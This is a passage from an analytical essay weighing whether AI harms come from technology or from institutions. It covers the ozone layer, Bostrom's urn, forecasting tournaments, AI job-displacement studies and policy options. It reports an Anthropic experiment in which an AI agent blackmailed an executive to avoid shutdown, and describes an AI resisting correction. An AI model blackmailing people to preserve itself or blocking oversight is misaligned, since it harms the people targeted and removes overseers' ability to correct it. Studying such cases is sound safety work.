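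In 1985, governments adopted a general agreement in Vienna that did not require specific cuts. That year, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, with losses far greater than earlier calculations had predicted. The negotiations became urgent only after that report, according to the Nobel Prize organisation's press release on the 1995 chemistry prize. In 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits.

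The Protocol addressed the free-riding that Leigh describes. Members made it expensive to stay out by restricting trade in CFCs with non-members. In 1990 they also created a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes, which made joining cheap. Every country eventually ratified the Protocol. Countries have now phased out 99% of the substances that damage the ozone layer, according to a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) figure cited in a Hungarian news report, Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026).

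The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly than governments acted. The WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites a 2022 assessment that expected ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level by about 2066, which would be 92 years after the first warning. The signs so far are good. At its worst, the 2025 hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons between 1990 and 2010 (WMO 2026). Natural variation explains some of the difference in any one year, so the long-term trend matters more than the latest hole.

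Success may make people less careful. In September 2026 the WMO warned that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). This fits Leigh's point that prevention is hard to see.

Institutions deserve much of the credit for the recovery, but they had favourable conditions. Few companies made CFCs, the evidence was unusually visible once the hole appeared, and chemists could develop substitutes. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, in *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995* (1997), said that humanity had been very lucky. One reason, he explained in his Nobel lecture, is that bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine does. If industry had used bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he thought, there might have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in every season, during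 the 1970s. The same government action, on the same dates, could then have been too late.

### Why "the main cause" has no clear answer

In each of these cases, the harm depended on both the technology and the institutions. An example with invented numbers shows why we cannot simply divide it between them:

| Total harm | Sound institutions | Weak institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Without the technology | 1 | 5 |
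| With the technology | 10 | 100 |

Under weak institutions, the technology raises harm from 5 units to 100, an increase of 95. Under sound ones, it raises harm from 1 unit to 10, an increase of 9. Weak institutions therefore add 90 units of harm when the technology is present (100 − 10) but only 4 when it is absent (5 − 1). Someone who looks at a society with weak institutions before and after the technology arrives will correctly attribute 95 units to the technology, while someone who compares weak and sound institutions in two societies that both have the technology will correctly attribute 90 units to weak institutions.

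We could average the two results for each cause:

- average effect of the technology = (95 + 9) ÷ 2 = 52
- average effect of weak institutions = (90 + 4) ÷ 2 = 47

These add up to 99, the whole difference between the best and worst cases. The technology alone adds 9 units and weak institutions alone add 4, so the other 86 occur only when both are present. The average splits those 86 equally, which makes the technology seem responsible for slightly more of the total, but nothing about the harm itself justifies an equal split.

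The ranking is also fragile because it depends on how much harm a society with weak institutions would suffer without the technology. If that harm were 15 units instead of 5, the averages would become 47 for the technology and 52 for weak institutions, making weak institutions the "main cause". This would happen even though nothing had changed in societies that have the technology, which are the only ones we are trying to help.

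A more useful question is which factor people can change in time. In the worst case, removing the technology saves 95 units and repairing the institutions saves 90, but the chances of success may be very different. If a technology is already in use everywhere, people might have a 10% chance of removing it and a 50% chance of repairing the institutions, so the expected savings are 9.5 and 45 units. If a scientist is about to publish a simple recipe for a deadly virus, there might be a 40% chance of stopping the publication and a 5% chance of preparing every country's institutions, so the expected savings are 38 and 4.5 units.

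These figures leave out the technology's benefits, which people would lose if they removed it. They also separate stopping a technology from institutions, although stopping one usually takes a law, a treaty or a professional norm. The practical choice is often between institutions that keep a technology from spreading and institutions that limit the harm once it has spread.

### Bostrom's urn

The second premise, that people usually have a workable adaptation available, is easiest to doubt for technologies nobody has invented yet. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, and he attributes this to luck. We cannot put a ball back, because we cannot un-invent a technology.

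His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out serious crimes.
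- Nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. That would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

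He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | Bostrom's example | Why ordinary institutions would struggle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | Police would have to stop every person willing to use one |
| 2a | A nuclear power can safely destroy its rival by striking first | Each side has a strong reason to attack before the other does |
| 2b | Greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20°C | Billions of people each gain a little from adding to the problem |
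| 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the Earth | Even careful people who cooperate would go ahead, because they think it is safe |

In the first example, persuading people not to use the bomb would help surprisingly little. Suppose the number of destructive people needed to devastate civilisation could lie anywhere in a range spanning five factors of ten, with each factor of ten about equally likely. Halving the number of willing people prevents the disaster only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. A halving covers about 0.3 of a factor of ten, so it reduces the risk by roughly 0.3 ÷ 5, or 6%. Bostrom thinks a reduction of 5% or 10% is plausible.

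He concludes that only two changes could protect the world from most black balls: policing that stops nearly every dangerous act before it happens, and global governance strong enough to control states. He imagines policing in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones while AI watches for suspicious behaviour. He estimates that this would take less than 1% of world GDP if it cost $140 per person each year. The system would take years to set up, and a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days, so people would have to build it before they needed it.

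A defender of the institutional argument can reply that Bostrom also makes institutions decisive. The danger in his hypothesis depends on the semi-anarchic condition, so a world that kept that condition and drew a black ball would have failed to adapt. This is true only if we count institutions that nobody has built. According to the second premise, workable adaptations usually exist, but constant surveillance of the whole world may not be workable. It could also help a government make itself permanent, which would replace one existential danger with another. Bostrom acknowledges that such systems could protect despotic regimes, and he does not claim that their benefits outweigh their harms.

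A better reply is that many dangerous technologies give people some time and places to intervene. For instance, governments could require customers to order DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of letting everyone buy a machine that makes it. That would be more like controlling uranium and plutonium than surveilling everyone on Earth. This approach would not help if the dangerous ingredients were as common as glass, so we have to judge the premise separately for each technology.

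History is of limited help here. Bostrom knows of no civilisation that its own inventions destroyed, but survivorship bias weakens that record as evidence about humanity as a whole. Inventions have, however, destroyed societies that did not make them. He suggests that European advances in ocean travel and warfare were a black ball for many indigenous peoples in the Americas and Australia. It is hard to name an adaptation those peoples could have made in time.

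### If there is no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares bluntly blame the technology in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superintelligence. As Leigh presents their argument, people are more likely to build a misaligned system than an aligned one, because the easiest way to build very powerful AI produces systems that pursue goals skilfully but do not quite share ours. Such a system could stop people from correcting it, which would leave courts, elections and regulators no chance to adapt.

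Leigh also describes an Anthropic experiment in which an AI system handling email at a simulated company found out that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most of the other leading systems Anthropic tested usually resorted to blackmail as well. The experiment shows that an AI system may act against an attempt to correct it. But the situation was artificial, and blackmailing one person is far from defeating every government, so the result supports only a small part of the argument.

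If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the bottom row of the earlier table should read 100 and 100, because good institutions would make no difference once someone had built the system. Institutions could still matter before then by preventing its construction, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to stop such systems from being built.

The dispute is then about whether we can proceed and correct problems as they appear. If the most dangerous failures would first show up in weaker systems that people could still switch off, developers could learn from accidents, as the nuclear power industry did. If the failures appeared only in a system already too powerful to stop, there would be no chance to correct the problem after the first accident.

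### When technology weakens the institutions

The table also has the limitation that it treats the strength of institutions as fixed, when a technology can change it. Suppose a society with sound institutions adopts a technology that weakens them, and the harm rises from 1 to 100. In the table, 90 of those units seem to come from weak institutions, but the technology caused that weakness too.

The early factories worked partly in this way. Handloom weavers had controlled their own hours, and some were more like independent traders than employees. In the factories, owners could watch workers closely and set their hours. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that this loss of power made it harder for workers to demand a share of the gains. They warn that AI could similarly help employers monitor workers and weaken their bargaining position. Gradual disempowerment would be a more extreme case, because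 people could lose the influence they need to reverse it.

A technology that weakens people in one way may leave them other sources of power. British workers lost control over their working day during industrialisation, but they later won the vote and the right to form unions. Factory towns brought together thousands of people with the same complaints, which probably made them easier to organise, and employers still needed their labour. AI could remove that need, so the recovery of British workers is less reassuring about AI than about earlier machines.

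This objection affects when people should act more than whether institutions matter. Protections such as independent courts or a right to strike are most valuable if people strengthen them before the technology weakens those who would defend them.

### Could the argument ever be wrong?

A critic can still complain that "failure to adapt" fits any outcome. The argument can escape this charge only if its defenders say what they would count as a realistic adaptation. They should name a particular measure, the people who could have adopted it and the date by which it was needed. They should also have some evidence that it would have worked, preferably because a comparable organisation or society had tried it. The cases above then come out differently:

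| Case | Possible adaptation | Evidence that it was realistic | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | Build higher or protect the generators | Onagawa survived the same tsunami | Failure to adapt |
| Ozone | Limit CFCs worldwide | Governments did it, and ozone is recovering | Adaptation worked, with some luck |
| Nuclear weapons | Abolish nearly all of them | South Africa gave up its few bombs, but it had no nuclear-armed superpower rival | Disputed |
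| Bombs from glass and batteries | Watch everyone, everywhere | No society has done this | Mostly the technology |

How much we blame institutions for the danger of nuclear weapons depends on how much political change we consider realistic. Every war counts as an institutional failure if we assume that rival governments could simply have trusted each other, and none does if we assume that they could never have acted differently. Most of the disagreement about whether institutions are to blame lies between these extremes, and facts about the bomb will not settle it.

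Requiring a precedent also makes the test too cautious. In 1980, no one could have pointed to a global environmental treaty that every country had ratified, so the test would have counted against the Montreal Protocol a few years before governments adopted it. A precedent is good evidence that an adaptation was possible, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it was impossible. Anyone who says that failure to adapt is the main danger from AI should therefore be able to name an adaptation that would be enough and describe a kind of AI system for which it would not be enough.

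## Estimating the probability, with job loss from AI as the worked case

People may fail to adopt a workable adaptation in time, and that failure may or may not end in catastrophe. Forecasters have tried to estimate the chance of the worst outcomes directly. Another method is to break the path to catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, which works better when some of the steps have already begun. Job loss from AI suits this method because economists can already look for it in payroll records.

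### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part. Some were experts in fields such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

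The organisers asked separately about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. The first two rows below show the median forecasts for all causes combined, from *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The other rows come from the tournament's questions about particular causes.

| Who forecast what, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
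|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, all causes | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| Experts, all causes | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| Superforecasters, AI | 2.1% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts, AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters, nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.07% | 2% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because dividing one group median by another does not give any individual's forecast. But the differences are large. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, yet they expected only about one in fifty nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with roughly one in five AI catastrophes. The blogger Scott Alexander suggests in *The Extinction Tournament*, his 2023 commentary on the results, that the share is higher for AI because AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

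The gap between the probabilities of catastrophe and extinction is only an upper limit on the chance of recovery, since survivors might remain in poverty or under a tyranny forever. The questions also leave out disasters that kill few people. A permanent dictatorship or the gradual disempowerment of humanity might not even count as a catastrophe by the tournament's definition, although either could be existential.

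The forecasts are also old. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the short-term predictions and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but that both had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so that July. This makes the 2022 figures a poor guide to what the same people would say today. It does not show that either group underestimated the risk of extinction, because AI can become capable sooner than expected without becoming more likely to kill everyone.

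*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a larger survey, conducted in late 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median answer was a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The survey's question is closer to the definition of an existential catastrophe than the tournament's was, but it combines two outcomes and does not cover recoverable disasters, so we cannot use it to calculate a gap.

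The wording of the question also affected the estimates. Some of the researchers estimated the chance that people would cause this outcome by failing to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the figure for AI causing it in any way. That can't be right, since one way for something to happen can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two versions, but chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a doubling. The more specific question probably raised the estimates by bringing a vivid story to mind.

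### Are these numbers worth anything?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give probabilities for their own predictions, and they argue that other people's estimates of AI risk lack a sound basis. A car insurer can count past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Nobody has a record of comparable AI catastrophes or a precise model of how one would happen, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and their estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more.

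Months of argument in the tournament left experts and superforecasters far apart. In a follow-up project in 2023, 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it spent weeks discussing their disagreement. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 0.1%, and the concerned group's was 20%. But when asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous and how bad the result would be.

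Narayanan and Kapoor also criticize what forecasters choose to predict. A forecasting question needs a clear answer, so question writers often settle for something easy to measure. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. An AI system could pass these exams and still be unable to replace physicists.

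One might reply that superforecasters have proved their skill on other questions. This is weak evidence about rare events, because the usual scoring methods hardly punish someone who exaggerates a tiny risk. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the true probability (when averaged over many similar events). Suppose a disaster has a true chance of 0.01% and someone says 1%, a hundred times too high. The average penalty is:

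(0.01 − 0.0001)² ≈ 0.0001

Someone who says that a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing heads receives a penalty of (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.01, a hundred times the penalty for being wrong by one percentage point. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still be wildly wrong about extinction. The tournament could not score extinction forecasts against events, since nobody would survive to be rewarded. The organisers instead rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers, which may have encouraged them to stay close to the consensus.

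But people who decline to give a number are still judging the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor call existential risks from AI "unlikely", which one reader might take to mean 20% and another 0.1%. A government that decides not to prepare also acts as if the probability were low enough to ignore. For this reason, Alexander finds the tournament's low figures hard to dismiss, even though he had previously put the chance of extinction from AI alone at 33%. He also compares the tournament's figures with Ord's 16% estimate, but that estimate covers every kind of existential catastrophe, so part of the difference comes from the definition.

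Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should base a policy on the difference between 1% and 2%. Rough numbers can still be useful if they show which assumptions the answer depends on and which of those assumptions people can check.

### Has AI started to take jobs?

Most studies of AI and jobs begin by estimating how *exposed* each occupation is, meaning how many of its tasks AI could do or speed up. Software developers are highly exposed, and construction workers are not. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, researchers then compare exposure with changes in employment. This can show that exposed jobs are doing worse, but other features of those jobs might be the cause.

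Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, and sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI.

They found no sign of widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. In the two most exposed groups, their employment fell by about 11%, while in the other three it grew by about 10%:

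0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Older workers in exposed jobs had no comparable shortfall.

Employers mostly produced this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people used Anthropic's Claude mainly to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or rose where they used it mainly to help with their own work. Base pay hardly changed. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience, which would explain why older workers have been safer.

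Even so, the missing jobs are few compared with the whole workforce. Young workers make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. If AI caused the entire difference of 21 percentage points, the missing jobs would be less than 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21, or about 1.2%, of employment at these firms. Some of the young people who would have held those jobs will have found other work.

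Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and they report three results that make it harder to say so:

- The most exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic, relative to the least exposed, and then declined. Of a 30-point fall since mid-2020, about 13 points only undid the boom. The other 17 took these jobs below their position in 2018 and 2019.
- Exposed jobs employ more graduates. When the researchers allow for this, the estimated decline for the most exposed young workers halves, from 18 points to 9. The lower figure is too cautious if AI harms graduates precisely because it can do what they learned at university.
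- Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's margin of error includes no gap at all.

Following the same firms also leaves out jobs at new ones. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a study of earlier automation in 84 American industries, examines why job losses show up before job creation. If new companies eventually create much of the replacement work, early studies of existing companies will make the losses look more permanent than they are.

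### The case for blaming remote work

The jobs most exposed to AI are often the easiest to do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that this overlap has misled other researchers. New employees who work from home are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, so companies may prefer people who already know the job.

They tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. AI exposure and suitability for remote work each predicted a fall in the share of new hires going to junior workers when considered alone. When they included both, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank and was often indistinguishable from zero.

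The estimated effect of remote work is fairly large. By 2025, about one in 20 new financial analyst hires had shifted from junior to senior workers, compared with construction carpentry, where remote work is rare. Lambert and Schindler found a similar pattern among firms and regions that had adopted remote work, so the result doesn't depend only on which jobs people could do from home.

The timing offers some support. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. He also suspects that remote work contributed.

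Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the pattern in their data remains after allowing for remote work, which reduces the decline for the most exposed young workers only from 18 points to 15. The gap also appears among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted less junior hiring. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll records.

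It is hard to choose between the two explanations because AI exposure and suitability for remote work have a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean that they put occupations in exactly the same order), so relatively few occupations can separate them. The ones that can, such as bank tellers, suggest that remote work is not the full explanation. But Lambert and Schindler make a good case that comparisons based on AI exposure alone exaggerate AI's effect, though they do not rule out a large effect on the wider labour market, or on junior hiring after 2025.

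The remedy depends on the cause, as does the forecast. If remote work is the problem, companies can bring new employees into the office more often or train managers to supervise them better, but better supervision won't bring the jobs back if AI can do the work that beginners used to do.

### What happened to the graduates of 2026?

By the summer of 2026, far more companies were using AI than in 2023, so any effect on new graduates should have been easier to see. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the official US household survey for June, July and August to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education.

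Unemployment in this group is always high in summer, nearly two percentage points above the rest of the year, so comparing summer with spring would make every year look like a crisis. Unemployment did not spike in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been actively looking added almost two points to the unemployment rate, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase. They did find some evidence that unemployment was higher where remote work was more common.

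A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed, so the result could be consistent with fewer young programmers. To look for this kind of change, Orr, Tucker and Warren's *Graduating Into Disruption* (2026) rated each university subject by the AI exposure of the jobs its graduates used to take. According to the US Census Bureau's summary of the paper, new graduates from the most exposed subjects had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

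But exposed workers are not the only ones having trouble. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over the last three years for young people with and without degrees, and argues that AI is therefore unlikely to be behind the weak job market. A general slowdown in hiring would hurt new entrants everywhere, and AI could still have made matters worse in particular occupations.

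The evidence that young people are struggling to enter jobs exposed to AI is fairly good, but the evidence that AI is the main reason is much weaker. There is no sign yet of job loss large enough to disrupt a whole society. We can't infer from this what more capable systems will do. A company that stops hiring juniors today could start dismissing experienced workers later, or it could need more people because its products have become cheaper.

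### From lost jobs to a lost future

Suppose that "large displacement" means that, within a few decades, AI takes over much of today's paid work faster than new work replaces it. For this to become an existential catastrophe, several more things have to happen. The probabilities below are invented, and they show only how the calculation works:

| Step, given that the earlier ones have happened | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
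|---|---|---|
| AI causes large displacement | 0.5 | 50% |
| Institutions fail to respond | 0.4 | 20% |
| Severe global harm follows | 0.2 | 4% |
| The harm is permanent | 0.1 | 0.4% |

The chance of an existential catastrophe by this route is 0.4%. The chance of severe global harm from which people could recover is 4% − 0.4% = 3.6%, nine times as high. In the other 96% of cases, the displacement never happens (50%), institutions manage it (30%), or they fail but the result is less than a global catastrophe (16%).

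If we raise the last probability from 0.1 to 0.5, the existential and recoverable figures both become 2%, and the total chance of severe harm stays at 4%. Two people could therefore agree about everything economists can measure, and about how likely a disaster is, but differ fivefold on the existential risk because they disagree about recovery.

In a calculation like this, doubling any one of the four probabilities doubles the existential figure. The most important input is therefore the one we are least sure about. The next table changes one probability at a time, using a range that someone might find reasonable:

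| Input | Range | Existential risk | Severe but recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large displacement | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.2% to 0.6% | 1.8% to 5.4% |
| Institutions fail | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2% to 0.8% | 1.8% to 7.2% |
| Severe global harm | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.1% to 1% | 0.9% to 9% |
| Permanent harm | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.04% to 2% | 4% down to 2% |

The estimate for existential risk depends most on permanence, and the estimate for recoverable harm depends most on the step from failed institutions to severe harm. The existential risk is 0.0025% if every input is at the bottom of its range and 15% if every input is at the top, which is 6,000 times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite this spread as an example of the problem they criticize.

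The dispute over remote work affects only the first row. If large displacement were certain, the probability of an existential outcome would rise only from 0.4% to 0.8%. Evidence about the later steps could change it much more.

### What evidence would change the inputs?

The most worrying sign of displacement would be a fall in employment among experienced workers in exposed jobs, especially if companies were dismissing them and other employers weren't hiring them. A rise in AI use without such a fall would be reassuring. Researchers could also compare similar companies that do and do not adopt AI, though this is difficult because adopters may already have been growing or shrinking.

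We could judge institutions by whether displaced people receive an income or find new work, and how long this takes. Governments can help a graduate who can't find a first job without settling the argument about remote work. If they fail to help a fairly small group with a visible problem, they are less likely to cope with a much larger group.

The Great Depression provides some evidence about the third step. Unemployment reached roughly a quarter of the workforce in the United States and more in Germany. The Nazi share of the German vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, and Hitler later started the Second World War. Historians still argue about how much unemployment contributed. Mass unemployment can help to cause a worldwide disaster but does not make one inevitable, since American democracy survived a similar economic shock. Even the Second World War, which killed about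 3% of the world's population, fell below the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, and the countries it ruined mostly rebuilt.

That recovery is weaker evidence against permanent harm than it seems, because employers and governments needed people's work after the war, while people displaced by AI might have lost much of their influence along with their jobs. The most useful evidence would show whether they could still change government policy or switch off the systems that had replaced them. The tournament's forecasts are only a rough check on the invented 0.1. Superforecasters expected about a ninth of catastrophes to end in extinction, which is close to that figure, but they were considering disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people rather than a gradual decline in the need for workers.

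### Four ways to get the calculation wrong

**Treating linked steps as independent can make an estimate too low.** In August 2015, the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Giving him an even chance at each stage makes his chance of winning 0.5⁶, or about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the first few stages has shown strengths that make him more likely to survive the rest, so the later probabilities should have been higher.

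The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one in which AI turns out to be fairly modest and one in which it is very powerful:

| | Modest AI | Powerful AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large displacement | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Institutions fail | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Severe global harm | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Permanent harm | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| All four | 0.008% | 2.6% | 1.3% |

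Multiplying the four averages gives 0.4%, as before. But the correct answer is the average of the two totals, 1.3%, which is more than three times as high. Nearly all the risk comes from the future in which AI is powerful, because every step is more likely there. Links between steps can also reduce the risk. If large job losses alarm voters enough to force a reform, institutions are less likely to fail after the losses than before them.

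**Leaving out other paths.** The 0.4% covers only cases in which institutions fail to respond, but they might also respond harmfully, for example by using surveillance and force to control unemployed protesters. If displacement had a 2% chance of leading to severe harm even when institutions responded, and that harm had the same one-in-ten chance of being permanent, this would add 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.06%. More importantly, the total risk from AI is higher than the risk from this one path, because AI could also cause an existential catastrophe in ways unrelated to jobs, such as by helping someone design a virus.

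**Counting one harm twice.** Bales warns about this when adding up harms that interact. Suppose one analyst estimates a 4% chance of a global catastrophe that involves job loss, and another estimates a 3% chance of one that involves political breakdown. Adding them gives 7%. But if there is a 2% chance of a single catastrophe that involves both, each analyst has already counted it, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

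4% + 3% − 2% = 5%

A longer list of dangers makes double counting more likely. Unemployment, inequality, extremism and distrust may look like four separate dangers when they are parts of the same scenario.

**An estimate can also miss other dangers that the disruption makes worse.** Job loss could be an existential risk factor, for example if a country struggling with mass unemployment abandoned an arms treaty or cut spending on disease monitoring. Suppose the existential risk from all other causes is 6%, and it rises to 8% if large displacement happens and institutions fail. Those two steps have a combined probability of 0.2, so they add 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 percentage points. In this example, the indirect effect is as large as the direct one, and the original calculation omits it. The indirect effect also doesn't require the harm from unemployment itself to be permanent. A few years of mass unemployment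 could be enough if a nuclear war or a pandemic began during them.

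## Choosing a response that fits the verdict

Governments have to respond to AI before anyone knows whether the disruption it causes is an existential threat. Some measures are worth taking either way, while others are worth taking in only one of the two cases.

Suppose a strict licensing system for AI would deprive society of 30 units of benefits and freedom, and let *p* be the chance that it prevents a disaster that would otherwise happen. If the disaster would do 100 units of recoverable damage, the system is worth having when *p* × 100 > 30, or when *p* is above 30%. If the disaster would be existential and we count it as 10,000 units, *p* only has to be above 0.3%. For any *p* between those figures, whether the system is worth having depends on the verdict. But if disease monitoring uses 5 units of resources and prevents 20 units of damage from ordinary outbreaks, it is worth having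 under either verdict, even if AI never helps anyone design a virus.

In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor sort policies for resilience into four groups, and they call three of these "no regret" because they would help whatever AI turns out to be:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, for instance by hiring technical experts into government and requiring developers to disclose more
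- setting up defences and warning systems, including incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers

Whether to adopt the fourth group of measures depends on the verdict, because they could make a superintelligence harder to control. They include promoting competition, releasing AI models openly and dividing oversight among several regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course is difficult after an open release, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

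Long pauses and outright bans are easiest to justify if the technology might otherwise cause an existential catastrophe.

### Resilience, restriction and slowing

| Strategy | How it reduces harm | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Limits damage and speeds recovery, whoever caused the harm | Money and effort from thousands of organisations | Preparations come too late, or nobody is left to recover |
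| Restricting who can build or hold the technology | Keeps dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them | Lost benefits, surveillance and concentrated power | The technology becomes cheap and spreads anyway |
| Slowing development | Gives institutions and safety researchers more time | Later benefits, and perhaps a lost lead over rivals | Nobody uses the time, or rivals carry on |

Narayanan and Kapoor defend resilience at greater length in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their main precedent is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically and fixed flaws faster. Governments did not restrict who could own a computer. The change was not painless, since for a while 15-year-olds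 could bring down major websites.

Resilience needs many organisations to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is why the United States has invested so little in it. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and someone can block the work at many points. But a president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies. The resilience strategy therefore depends on ordinary government competence, and adaptation is slow because that competence is lacking.

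Restriction has a different weakness, which is that it gets harder to enforce as the technology gets cheaper. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, points out that the most advanced AI systems keep getting more expensive to build, while any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that, according to Bernardi and colleagues. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner imagines that nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors who once watched a few enrichment plants would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

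This objection applies to attempts to keep a particular ability, such as designing a virus, away from terrorists, but it is much weaker against limits on the most powerful systems. As Toner says, export controls on chips cannot stop someone from running eight of them in a basement, but they can reduce the number of organisations able to assemble hundreds of thousands. Restriction therefore makes more sense for people who fear superintelligence than for people who mainly fear misuse.

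In the earlier model of the adaptation lag, slowing capability growth is not enough by itself. If capability doubled every eight months instead of every four, the share that a three-year response leaves unanswered would fall only from 99.8% to about 96%. If institutions also responded within six months, the unanswered share would fall to 41%, compared with 65% with four-month doubling.

A slowdown can also be conditional. Alaga and Schuett propose such a scheme in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some research, other developers would pause related work, and they would resume once they had adequate safeguards. This avoids stopping harmless projects, but it relies on tests that detect the danger and on competitors keeping their word.

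### Using a delay to prepare

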